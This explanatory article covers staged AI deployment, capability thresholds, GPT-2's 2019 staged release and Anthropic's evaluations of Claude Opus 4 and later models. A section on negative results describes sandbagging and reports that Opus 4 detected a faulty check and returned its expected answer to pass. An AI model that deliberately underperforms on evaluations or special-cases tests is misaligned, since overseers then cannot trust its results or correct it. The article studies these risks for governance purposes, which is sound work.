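# Staged deployment of AI systems by capability thresholds, and the assumption of a single development path

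## What staged deployment, capability thresholds and a single development path mean

Staged deployment is the practice of widening access to an AI system in steps, with a decision point, called a gate, before each step. A developer may first use a new model only inside the company, then open it to outside testers and selected customers, and later to anyone who signs up. Since 2023, the developers of the most capable models have increasingly tied their gates to capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a described ability, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. Once a model has or may have that ability, the developer must put stated safeguards in place or stop.

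METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed policies of this kind in 2023, and the first company tried one out that September. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more joined them later. By December 2025 twelve companies had published a policy, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that describes their thresholds, and signatories of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must define risk tiers in terms of model capabilities.

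Schemes of this sort often make the single-path assumption, which is that all systems can be ranked on a single scale, capabilities appear in a known sequence, and every developer reaches them by the same technical means. How much of this assumption a gate needs depends on the gate's details.

### The steps of a gate

Work on a gate begins with a threat model, an account of who might use the system to do harm, by what steps and with what result. Analysts can start from a catastrophe, such as the release of a pathogen, and ask what an AI model could contribute to it, or they can start from what models can already do and work out how that could be misused. Good threat modelling combines the two, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey of practice by the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum is the industry's own association, and its members include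 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The developer uses the threat model to identify the capability that would make the threat real. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, for example, sets a threshold at the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Whether a model helps depends on what it is compared with. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021 and Anthropic uses a fixed baseline of 2023, whereas Meta asks whether a model makes possible anything that existing tools, including rival models, do not. With a moving baseline like Meta's, successive models can each add too little risk to cross a threshold while the total risk keeps growing, a known weakness that the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep".

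Next comes the choice of tests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes three common types:

- A relative assessment compares the new model's benchmark scores with those of a model that the developer has already cleared. It takes days.
- A bottleneck assessment checks for a particular skill that experts think stands between an attacker and success, such as carrying out laboratory protocols. It takes anywhere from a few days to a couple of weeks.
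- A threat simulation has novices work through a harmless imitation of the attack, some with the model and some without, and measures the difference in their success. It costs too much to run for every model.

A score means little unless the testers have tried to bring out the model's best performance, which is called elicitation. A model trained to refuse dangerous questions will fail a test of weapons knowledge even if it has the information to answer every question, and an attacker may later find a way around the refusals. Testers therefore use a version of the model that rarely refuses, give it tools and supporting software, and sometimes train it further on the task. OpenAI still treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, because prompting methods and tools keep improving after the test.

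The developer then compares the result with the threshold, which is hard because the threshold describes a real-world ability and the test yields a number. One common approach is to compare people using the model with human experts. If novices with the model still perform well below the level of someone with a doctorate in virology, the developer concludes that the bottleneck is still in place. Because any such conclusion may be wrong, a careful developer acts before the model reaches the threshold. The EU's Code of Practice requires this safety margin to be wide enough to cover gains in capability after the test, weak elicitation during it, and users getting around safeguards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that companies often leave the margin out in practice.

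A model that stays below the threshold proceeds to the next stage. If a model reaches it, the developer must decide whether the safeguards make the planned deployment acceptable. The decision can depend on whether the company hosts the model and can switch it off, or releases the weights for anyone to download. Few companies set a numerical limit for acceptability, but xAI requires its models to answer fewer than one in twenty of the restricted queries in its internal biology and chemistry set.

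The people who test a model usually do not decide whether to deploy it. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decides and accepts any remaining risk. Besides approving or refusing deployment, a company can admit only trusted partners, cap usage, or start with a small deployment while testing continues. The decision can also be revisited. Microsoft reassesses its leading models at least every six months. Naver, a South Korean internet company, aims to test every quarter, and sooner if performance has grown sixfold.

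### Capability, risk and compute thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes capability thresholds, which limit what a model can do, from two other kinds. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm. In American aviation, for example, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. A compute threshold, like the one in the EU's AI Act, limits the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

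Koessler and colleagues argue that a risk threshold is in principle the right instrument, because society cares about harm. But nobody can yet estimate the risk from an AI model reliably, and capabilities are easier to test. Harm depends partly on capabilities, since a model that cannot explain how to make a toxin will not help anyone to make it. A capability threshold can therefore stand in for a risk threshold, but only imperfectly, because harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how skilled they are, and how well society has prepared. Training compute is in turn a proxy for capability, so it is an even less direct measure of risk. Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter, to pick out the models that deserve a closer look.

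Under the recommended approach, a company or, preferably, a regulator first sets a limit on acceptable risk. Analysts then work out how a model's capabilities could lead to harm, and estimate the level of capability at which the risk would exceed that limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, which the company mainly relies on when deciding whether to proceed.

Without the first step, a company cannot tell whether its thresholds for cyberattacks and for biological weapons allow the same amount of risk. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to disaster and paid little attention to how likely that was, which can make a threshold stricter than necessary. They acknowledge that a company with a product to sell has an incentive to underestimate risk, which is one reason they think risk estimates should inform decisions but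 not determine them.

Experts seem to accept this division of labour. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) put 98 statements to 166 specialists in the autumn of 2024. Respondents generally wanted several types of threshold with separate purposes, and widely agreed that training compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable. They disagreed most about whether any threshold should use training compute at all. On a scale from −2 to 2, the idea that companies alone should set thresholds scored −1.43, the lowest of all the statements, even though companies wrote all the policies that METR surveyed. Schuett also worked on the earlier paper, and the questionnaire used its definitions, so the survey is weak support for that scheme but better evidence on who should set the limits.

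### What twelve company policies share

METR went through the twelve policies and recorded which of nine elements each contained.

| Element | Policies that include it (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 |
| Accountability arrangements | 12 |
| Provision for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
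| Timing or frequency of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Full elicitation of capabilities | 7 |

All twelve policies promise safeguards, but fewer include the other elements a gate needs to work. Only six (those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft) contain all nine elements. Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA have no capability thresholds. Magic and xAI have thresholds but make no commitment to full elicitation, and METR notes that both rely more heavily on benchmark scores than most. That combination is awkward because a model can pass if testers don't try hard enough to bring out its dangerous capabilities.

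Policies that share an element, such as thresholds, can also use it very differently. Meta does not release a model in its "high" category, and it stops developing a model in its "critical" category if it cannot mitigate the risk. Ziosi and colleagues point out that Anthropic and OpenAI use thresholds more to determine which safeguards a model needs, with each higher threshold requiring a stricter set.

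METR's survey counted written commitments without checking what companies did, and companies can revise those commitments. The survey used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, but METR's index of company policies, *Published company policies*, now lists version 3.1. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research institute GovAI, Anthropic turned some of its earlier promises into recommendations for the whole industry, which it will try to advance but no longer commits to following alone. It kept an unconditional commitment to safeguards at its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

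### Three claims inside the single-path assumption

The single-path assumption contains three claims, and one can fail while another holds:

- **One dimension.** One can rank any two systems on a single scale.
- **Fixed order.** Capabilities arrive in the same sequence for everyone.
- **One route.** All developers reach those capabilities by the same technical means.

The split is a device for comparing the eight cases that follow, and not an established classification.

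Treating capability as one dimension requires deciding which of two systems is more capable overall, even when each is better at a different task. For example, system A might score 80 on a coding test and 40 on a biology test, while system B scores 60 on both.

| Weight on coding / biology | A's overall score | B's overall score | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 60 | 60 | neither |
| 60 / 40 | 64 | 60 | A |
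| 40 / 60 | 56 | 60 | B |

With equal weights, A and B tie, and any change in the weights, however slight, decides which scores higher. The systems themselves are the same in every row. A capability threshold of 50 on the biology test stops B and lets A through regardless of the weights. A limit on general capability, however, depends on them. With the 60/40 weights, a limit at an overall score of 62 stops A and lets B through, which is the opposite of what someone worried about biology would want.

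Mathematicians call this the difference between a partial order and a total order. Suppose a system ranks above another only if it is at least as good at everything and better at something. A system C with scores of 85 and 65 then ranks above both A and B, but A and B have no rank relative to each other, so the order is partial. In a total order every pair is ranked, and taking an average produces such an order, apart from ties. Any average with positive weights puts C first. The choice of weights affects only the order of pairs like A and B, where each system is better at something. A general level therefore requires an overall ranking of systems, while a threshold for one capability does not.

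The biology score is also an average of knowledge, planning and laboratory troubleshooting, so it can have the same problem. Bottleneck assessments reduce this problem by testing one skill at a time.

A developer may also rely on an overall ranking earlier, when deciding which models to test. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers typically skip the full assessment for models that look likely to stay well below the leaders on broad indicators, such as general reasoning benchmarks. A developer that has tested and cleared A could then skip the biology test for B because B scores lower on the 60/40 average, even though B would have failed that test. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, guards against this by comparing models on benchmarks relevant to the hazard in question. The Frontier Model Forum likewise acknowledges that a new ability useful for laboratory work could call for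 thorough testing even in a model with unremarkable general scores.

A developer with thresholds in several fields still has to make a single decision about whether to release a model or hold it back. Using a weighted sum of risks requires deciding how much each risk counts, which the rule "stop if the model exceeds any threshold without adequate safeguards" avoids. Ziosi and colleagues find that company frameworks mostly leave this step implicit, and that it remains unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

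A developer that uses one capability as a warning sign for another relies on the two appearing in a fixed order. Magic, which builds coding models, committed to running a full set of dangerous-capability tests, covering biological weapons as well as cyberattacks, once its models passed 50% on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench. This trigger works only if the models become that good at coding no later than they develop dangerous skill in biology. That is a reasonable assumption for a company that trains its models to write code, but it would be a poor one for a company that trains on biological data.

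The assumption that abilities arrive in a fixed order is separate from the assumption that capability has one dimension. A and B may both have reached 50 in coding before they came close to 50 in biology, yet they have no agreed ranking. Conversely, the 60/40 average ranks A above B even though A lacks the biology ability that B has. One dimension would imply a fixed order only in its strictest form, where the better system is at least as good at everything, because then no system could have an ability that a higher-ranked one lacked.

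Any limit stated in terms of how a developer built a model assumes a single development path. Two developers can reach the same biology score, one through a larger pretraining run (the first phase, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of data) and the other through better post-training, the later phase that shapes what the model does. A biology test catches both models, while a limit on the size of the pretraining run catches only the first. Anthropic faced this problem when defining how much a model must improve before it needs a new full assessment. Version 2.2 of its policy sets one trigger at a fourfold increase in "effective compute" and another at six months' accumulated fine-tuning and other work on elicitation. Anthropic explained that it used calendar time for the second because it had no metric for such improvements. The Frontier Model Forum notes that some developers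 exempt models below a certain amount of training compute from assessment, but do not extend this exemption to specialised models, such as those that learn mainly from biological sequences.

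## GPT-2 in 2019: release in order of model size

In 2019, four years before METR proposed capability thresholds, OpenAI published a language model called GPT-2 in four steps, a practice it called staged release. It had trained the model in four sizes, measured in parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

| Released (2019) | Parameters | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
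| February | 124 million | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes, and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A report on the release so far, and a legal agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A better detector, and an updated report |

OpenAI's first posts give the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, but these are the same models.

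### What OpenAI feared

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in the text of 8 million web pages. Given an opening passage, the largest version could continue it coherently for a page or more. It did badly on technical subjects, but on familiar topics such as Brexit about half of its samples were reasonable. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI's post announcing the model, warned that people could use such systems to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate spam, phishing and abusive posts. OpenAI therefore published only the smallest version and withheld the larger versions' weights, the training data and the training code.

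In February, before it had a four-step plan, OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It called its release decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. In May it announced staged release and said it would also share the two largest versions with partners in AI and security. The pauses between releases were meant to give people time to study the models, discuss their effects on society, and judge what each release had changed.

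Before the May release, OpenAI considered how easily different users could get coherent text from each size, how much human effort this took, how soon others might publish something similar, and how much demand there was for beneficial uses. It judged the 355-million-parameter version riskier than the smallest but much less risky than the largest. It also believed many other groups could already train a model of similar ability. This second reason would apply even to a dangerous model, because withholding one achieves little if others can easily make their own.

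### Evidence gathered between the releases

By August, researchers at four universities and institutes were studying both the 774-million version and the unreleased largest one. In early results from a team at Cornell University, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had selected some of the samples, as a disinformation team would, so the figure reflects human selection as well as the model's ability. In the post releasing the 774-million version, OpenAI wrote that findings like this made it more cautious about releasing language models.

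For the final decision, the Cornell team had people rate the credibility of text from different sizes of the model on a ten-point scale. The version with 355 million parameters scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the 1.5-billion version 6.91. Each step roughly doubled the number of parameters, but the first added 0.65 points and the second only 0.19. OpenAI said the small second gain made it more inclined to release the largest version. This reasoning is vulnerable to risk creep because it compares each version only with the one released just before it. The largest version scored 0.84 points higher than the 355-million version.

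GPT-2's text was hard to detect reliably. OpenAI's November detector caught about 95% of text from the largest version, but OpenAI had estimated in August that a working system would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. Suppose a website receives a million posts, of which GPT-2 wrote 10,000. A detector that is right 95% of the time on both kinds of post catches 9,500 of GPT-2's posts but also flags 49,500 human ones, so about five in six of its flags are wrong. At 99.9%, it catches 9,990 of GPT-2's posts and wrongly flags 990 human ones. OpenAI concluded that a detector like its own should be used only alongside human judgement and data about where a text came from.

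Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on texts from four ideological positions (white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism) and showed that the resulting models could generate extremist propaganda for each. They did not show that anyone was attempting this kind of misuse.

In November, OpenAI reported that it had seen "no strong evidence" of misuse. It had come across some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. This is modest reassurance, because OpenAI cannot see what people do with a model they have downloaded and run on their own machines, and the 774-million-parameter version had been public for only about three months. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

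### Whether a small model can preview a large one

Staging by size made sense because the four versions differed mainly in size. They shared a design and a training task, and OpenAI described GPT-2 as a direct scale-up of its predecessor, GPT, with more than ten times the parameters and data. If the quality of the text rises steadily with size, people who study the 355-million-parameter version learn roughly what to expect from the next one. A harm that depends on fluent text should then appear first in a mild form. The credibility scores OpenAI reported for three of the sizes fit this pattern.

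But the inference works only for harms that grow gradually with model size. Suppose the largest version had been able to write working malicious software, while the 774-million-parameter version could not do so at all. Nine months of watching the smaller versions would have found no misuse of this kind, and OpenAI might well have taken that as a sign that the largest was safe. The credibility survey would not have detected the ability either, because it measured only how believable the text was.

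The partners had access to the largest version and might have found it, but only by accident, because their projects were about disinformation, extremism, bias and detection. If they had missed it, OpenAI would have published the weights in November, with no way to take them back.

This possibility was already worth taking seriously in 2019. GPT-2 could translate and summarise a little without training specific to those tasks, and OpenAI called some of these results surprising. By August a developer had used GPT-2 to build a code-completion tool, an application OpenAI had not listed in February. That use was harmless, but it shows that a list of expected abilities can be incomplete.

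In May, OpenAI published sample texts that included output from the 1.5-billion-parameter version, so outside researchers could study the largest model's writing six months before they could run it. This mattered for detection because OpenAI found that text from larger models was harder to recognise, and that detectors trained on such text were more accurate and robust. Samples can show how a model writes, but only tests on the largest model itself could show what it would do when given a new task or further training, and a capability threshold requires such tests.

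### Two students and a copy of the largest version

In August 2019, soon after OpenAI released the 774-million version, two master's students at Brown University published their own model with 1.5 billion parameters. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen had no previous experience in language modelling. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, in *OpenGPT-2*, explain how they did it:

- They started from the code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and changed its training task to match GPT-2's. They left most of the other settings alone.
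- OpenAI had not published its training data, but it had described how it chose web pages, by following links that Reddit users had rated well. The students collected pages in the same way, then removed duplicates, very short documents and Wikipedia articles.
- They trained the model on cloud computers that Google provided. They valued the computing at about $50,000, and noted that slower training would cost much less.

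The copy reached a similar perplexity to GPT-2 on most of the datasets tested. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and lower is better. Similar perplexity is good evidence that the two models predict text about equally well, but they may still differ in some abilities.

Gokaslan and colleagues argued that OpenAI's delay could work only if GPT-2 was hard to reproduce, and that they had shown it was not. They also thought publishing would help defenders, because large language models were the best tools available for recognising generated text.

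Another student, Connor Leahy, reported in *Addendum* that his own 1.5-billion-parameter copy matched GPT-2 in most technical details but performed significantly worse. So the number of parameters is an unreliable guide to ability, even among models of almost the same design.

In February OpenAI wrote that some researchers could reproduce its results, and that it hoped to limit how many groups could do so at first and to gain time for discussion. The approach worked for about six months. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, none of which had published a full-size model. The makers of Grover and the software company Hugging Face had adopted their own staged approaches. AI21 Labs, a start-up, released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator, explaining that this was equivalent in size to the public versions of Grover and GPT-2.

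AI21's decision shows how other developers came to use OpenAI's steps as a standard. Parameter count worked as a standard because these groups were all building the same type of model, so a given size meant roughly the same thing for each. The arrangement therefore depended on developers following one technical route and on voluntary restraint by every group that could copy GPT-2. It broke down when two students decided not to hold back.

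A developer that controls only its own release schedule can delay a capability only until another capable group publishes, and how much the delay protects people depends on what they do with the time. By November other developers had released language models larger than GPT-2, so withholding its largest version would have protected the public very little. OpenAI published that version, saying it wanted to give the AI community an example of a complete staged release.

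### Objections from researchers

Some researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger to get attention. The Next Web quotes Matt Gardner, who works on language processing, complaining that journalists had seen the large model before the announcement, while no researcher that he knew of had. "Yes, they intentionally blew it up," he wrote. Jack Clark of OpenAI had said a few days earlier that part of the purpose was to start a discussion of questions such as who should assess the risk of a system whose abilities emerge only through testing. The partnerships that began in May partly addressed Gardner's complaint, but only for researchers OpenAI selected.

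Others objected to the loss of openness. The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, published an appeal for the model's release, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, and a defence of OpenAI's decision, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*. The defence responded to a common comparison with Photoshop, which had also made it possible to fake media. It argued that fakes had never been so easy to produce, and that people had never relied so heavily on social media to find out what was true. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) made a case for release because that side had received little careful thought, but did not claim to know which decision was right.

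In its replies, OpenAI addressed access to the model more than access to what was needed to study how it was made. The students tried several times to reach GPT-2's creators for technical details, without success, and could not check whether their data matched the original. According to Gokaslan, OpenAI never published the training data or the training code, even after it released all the weights.

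OpenWebText, the students' substitute for OpenAI's unreleased training data, was for part of early 2023 the most downloaded of some 20,000 datasets on Hugging Face's website, with about 1.2 million downloads in February alone, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023). The article also reports that the dataset played an important part in the development of RoBERTa, a language model from Facebook. OpenAI built its November detector on RoBERTa, so its defence against GPT-2's misuse drew on an imitation of the data it had withheld.

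### How the term changed

Developers never published the weights of many leading models that came after GPT-2. Customers instead send requests to the developer's computers through an interface, usually called an API, and the developer decides who may use the model and for what. Stein-Perlman's *Staged release* notes that the term "staged release" has lost its precise meaning for models of this kind. A company might still release a weaker version first, but it might instead admit a small group of users before everyone else, or launch the full model with some functions switched off, such as further training by customers. Each of these practices starts with a limited release, which gives the developer time to find and fix problems.

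Stein-Perlman doubts that staged release adds much when each new model is only slightly better than the last. It would also be unnecessary if a company tested thoroughly for dangerous capabilities, left a safety margin and monitored its users well, but his impression was that no company did all of this. He expected staging to matter more once small advances could make catastrophic misuse possible. That concern had become pressing by the time OpenAI restricted access to GPT-6 Astra in 2026. He tentatively recommends launching the most capable models without letting customers train them further or use them with powerful supporting software, or limiting those functions to trusted users and to groups small enough to monitor closely.

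GPT-2's release depended on inferring a large model's abilities from those of a small one. Widening access to one finished model avoids this, because the first users try the same model that everyone else will get later. The developer instead has to judge whether a few selected customers will discover what a much larger public, including people who intend harm, would discover. If those customers miss something, a company that hosts the model can still restrict it or switch it off. OpenAI could not do this with any version of GPT-2 once it had published the weights.

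## Claude Opus 4 and its successors: safeguards triggered when a capability cannot be ruled out

Anthropic tests each new Claude model directly before release instead of relying on tests of smaller versions, but it must still decide what to do when the results are inconclusive. When this happened with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic released the model under stricter safeguards than any earlier Claude model, although it had not established that Opus 4 needed them.

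### AI Safety Levels

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, defines AI Safety Levels (ASLs) modeled on the four biosafety levels for laboratories that work with microbes. As with microbes, more dangerous systems require stricter precautions. Level 1 was for systems that pose no real risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. Until Opus 4, Anthropic released its models under level 2.

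At level 2, Anthropic trains the model to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and protects the weights against opportunistic thieves. Level 3 safeguards must withstand sophisticated non-state attackers. When it activated level 3, Anthropic explained that the new precautions against misuse centre on classifiers, separate AI systems that monitor what users type and what the model answers, and block a narrow class of weapons-related material. The classifiers mainly target universal jailbreaks, which repeatedly get around a model's refusals and could help someone throughout a long project. They are not meant to stop a user from learning a single fact, such as the chemical formula of sarin.

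The security half of level 3 consists of more than 100 controls. One requires two people to approve access to the weights. Another limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold them. A large model's weights take up a lot of space, so copying them out at the limited speed would take a thief a long time and give Anthropic a better chance of noticing.

A developer learns what a new model can do only by testing it, and may still be unsure afterwards, whereas a microbiologist usually knows what organism is in the flask before choosing a biosafety level. Anthropic's policy dealt with this uncertainty by requiring the higher level of safeguards if a model had reached a capability threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it.

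Anthropic called its decision on Opus 4 precautionary and said the policy allowed it to use a higher level than it was sure it needed. But the company also said it could not rule the capability out, which under its own rule was enough to require level 3, so the step was less optional than that description suggests. Anthropic had foreseen the problem when it released the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and it moved early to try out the new safeguards before a model clearly needed them. It reserved the right to remove them if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

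### The biological tests

Ho and Berg, of the research institute Epoch AI, asked how Anthropic had reached its conclusion. Most of the evidence is in the model's system card, which reports Anthropic's tests of Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released with it. Anthropic distinguishes rule-out tests, meant to show that a model is below a threshold, from rule-in tests, meant to show that it has crossed one. Most were rule-out tests, because proving that a model has crossed a threshold usually takes a trial with human participants.

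The level 3 threshold covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but Anthropic's own tests covered only biology. For chemical weapons, it relied on analysis by British and American government institutes, and for nuclear and radiological weapons, on the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which shares only general findings with the company.

The most direct evidence came from a trial that measured how much Claude helps people plan a biological attack. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others could also use a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans on the key steps. Uplift is the average score of a group with Claude divided by the average score of the group without it.

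| Group | Average score | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | – |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |

Anthropic had judged in advance that an uplift of 2.8 or less would be acceptable and that 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4 scored 2.53, within the acceptable range, but Anthropic considered this too close to 2.8 to rule the capability out.

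That was sensible with groups this small. If the internet-only group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, which is well within the reported spread, the uplift would have been almost 2.9. The upper value was of little use because no model could have reached it. With the internet-only group at 25%, even a perfect score gives an uplift of only 4. Anthropic's alternative criterion was a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8. If that means the difference between the two scores, it was also unreachable, since the largest possible difference was 0.75. On that reading, the trial could rule out a dangerous capability or be inconclusive, but it could not confirm one.

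Every participant's plan also contained critical failures, with or without Claude, and writing a plan is much easier than building a working weapon. Anthropic acknowledged that such trials are much weaker than real-world evidence because they leave out hands-on skill, access to materials and persistence. However, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) compared seven developers and listed such a trial only for Anthropic.

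The other tests gave mixed results:

| Test | Value set in advance | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2 | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 72% | 63.5% |
| Virology questions with images | Expert average, 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Weapons knowledge questions | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
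| Designing DNA that evades suppliers' screening | A working design that also escapes screening | Not reached | Not reached |

Opus 4 crossed the upper threshold on one of the virology tasks, which gave each model five attempts. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists questioned the models for three days and found that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in some parts of acquiring a weapon. On the knowledge questions, however, it did slightly worse than Sonnet 3.7, which had beaten the experts on 18.

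Anthropic decided by judgement, using its preset values as evidence. The uplift trial would have cleared Opus 4 under those values, but Anthropic still applied level 3. Sonnet 4 scored above 50% on both virology tasks, so neither ruled the capability out, yet Anthropic left that model at level 2 after weighing all the evidence. It disregarded the image questions because even Sonnet 3.7 had already outscored the experts. An outsider checking the decision would have to check Anthropic's judgement as well as the scores.

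The same results show how hard it is to rank models, even within biology. Sonnet 4 did better than Sonnet 3.7 on the virology tasks but worse on the image questions. Opus 4 improved on several level 3 tests but performed about as well as Sonnet 3.7 on those for level 4, which concerns help for state weapons programmes, including the design of new weapons. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4 was still far from level 4.

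### What a negative result shows

A negative test result can mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to elicit it. Anthropic's elicitation had gaps. On the first virology task, the finished models scored higher than the versions without safeguards, which were supposed to show the full ability. Participants using Sonnet 4 in the uplift trial had an earlier, probably less capable version, so the measured uplift of 1.70 may be too low.

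A score also depends on how many attempts the testers count. On a set of questions about unusual biological engineering, Opus 4 averaged 0.45, but counting only its best answer out of 30 raised the score to 0.81. Anthropic used the average because an attacker could not easily tell which answers were right, although one with a laboratory or a better-informed colleague might be able to.

Models may also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. If training has left a model tending to avoid restrictions, and it can work out that a high score would lead to them, it may give wrong answers that look like honest mistakes. Further training on the task can sometimes expose the hidden ability, but only if the testers have good answers to train on.

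A model that can recognise a test can more easily underperform on purpose. Recognition can also spoil a result without deliberate underperformance, because the model might refuse more often or take more care when the situation looks artificial. Anthropic's system card describes a programming example in which Opus 4 had to write a function that would pass a set of checks, one of which was faulty. It added code that detected when the faulty check was running and returned the answer that the check expected. Opus 4 got an undeserved pass this way, but a model that can tell one check from another could also hide an ability.

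The more often a test detects an ability in models that have it, the more a negative result should reassure a developer. Suppose there is a 30% chance before testing that a model has the ability, and the test gives a false alarm for 5% of models without it. Among 1,000 such models, 300 have the ability and 700 do not.

| | Test detects 80% | Test detects 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Negative results from models with the ability | 60 | 150 |
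| Negative results from models without it | 665 | 665 |
| Chance that a model with a negative result has the ability | 60 / 725, about 8% | 150 / 815, about 18% |
| Chance that a model with a positive result has the ability | 240 / 275, about 87% | 150 / 185, about 81% |

If *p* is the initial chance, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the chance after a negative result is *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

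These invented figures show why positive and negative results deserve different treatment. A positive result is strong evidence with either test. A negative result from the weaker test only reduces the chance that the model has the ability from 30% to 18%. To bring it below 5%, the test would have to detect the ability about 88% of the time when it is present. Developers rarely know their tests' detection rates, because measuring them requires models that are known to have the ability.

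A second negative result adds almost nothing if both tests miss an ability for the same reason. A model that hides its ability in one test will probably hide it in the next, and prompts that fail to bring out an ability in one test may also fail in the other. If the results were independent, two negatives from the weaker test would leave about an 11% chance that the model has the ability.

Anthropic's rule for Opus 4 requires safeguards until the developer can rule a capability out. A good argument for this rule is that it gives the developer a reason to build better tests, because a poor test leaves the safeguards in place. If safeguards were required only after a positive result, the developer would benefit from a poor test. The drawback of Anthropic's rule is that some models will carry safeguards they do not need. This drawback is fairly small for classifiers, which use moderate extra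 computing power and sometimes block a legitimate question. It is much larger when the required response is to stop developing a model.

### From numbered levels to separate thresholds

Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause if it did not have the required precautions in place, according to GovAI. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to a unilateral pause (Anthropic, 2026).

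Anthropic presented the new version as a way to keep what had worked and to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. According to a summary by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic reviewed the first two years and said it had succeeded in building the level 3 safeguards, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had written their own frameworks. But it also said that the policy had not produced agreement about how dangerous particular models were, especially in biology, and that governments had acted slowly.

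The first of these disappointments affects the basis of the scheme, because a promise to stop at a threshold assumes that people can tell when a model has reached it. The tests of Opus 4 could not settle whether it had. A company that stops on such evidence bears all the losses from stopping, while a competitor with a similar model can interpret its own test results more favorably and continue.

thezvi objects that Anthropic has given up firm barriers to release in favour of arguments that seem reasonable to the company itself. He adds that it had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient, and had done too little to prepare for level 4. In Anthropic's defence, the old promises were never irrevocable. The company could always revise its policy, and had warned that it might drop important commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Still, a company that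 breaks or rewrites a public promise has to explain itself, and this gives outsiders a hold on it that they lose when each release depends on a fresh weighing of costs and benefits. The critics are right that something of value went, even if it was less than a guarantee.

The way Anthropic classifies its models changed as well. It had tested Opus 4 separately for weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous work, but the outcome was a single safety level for the model. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, a model from the summer of 2026, Anthropic reports its position on several thresholds, each with its own answer:

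- **CB-1** concerns help with making known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic treats Opus 5 as having this capability.
- **CB-2** concerns help with making new ones. Anthropic judges that Opus 5 does not have this capability.
- **Automated AI research** concerns a model that could replace Anthropic's researchers and engineers, or dramatically speed up the company's progress. Anthropic judges that Opus 5 is below this threshold.

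The numbered levels are still used as names for sets of safeguards. Anthropic gives Opus 5 the same ASL-3 protections as the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 because it judges that Opus 5 poses no more chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5, another of its models. OpenAI also sets separate thresholds for each field, as the releases of its GPT-6 models show.

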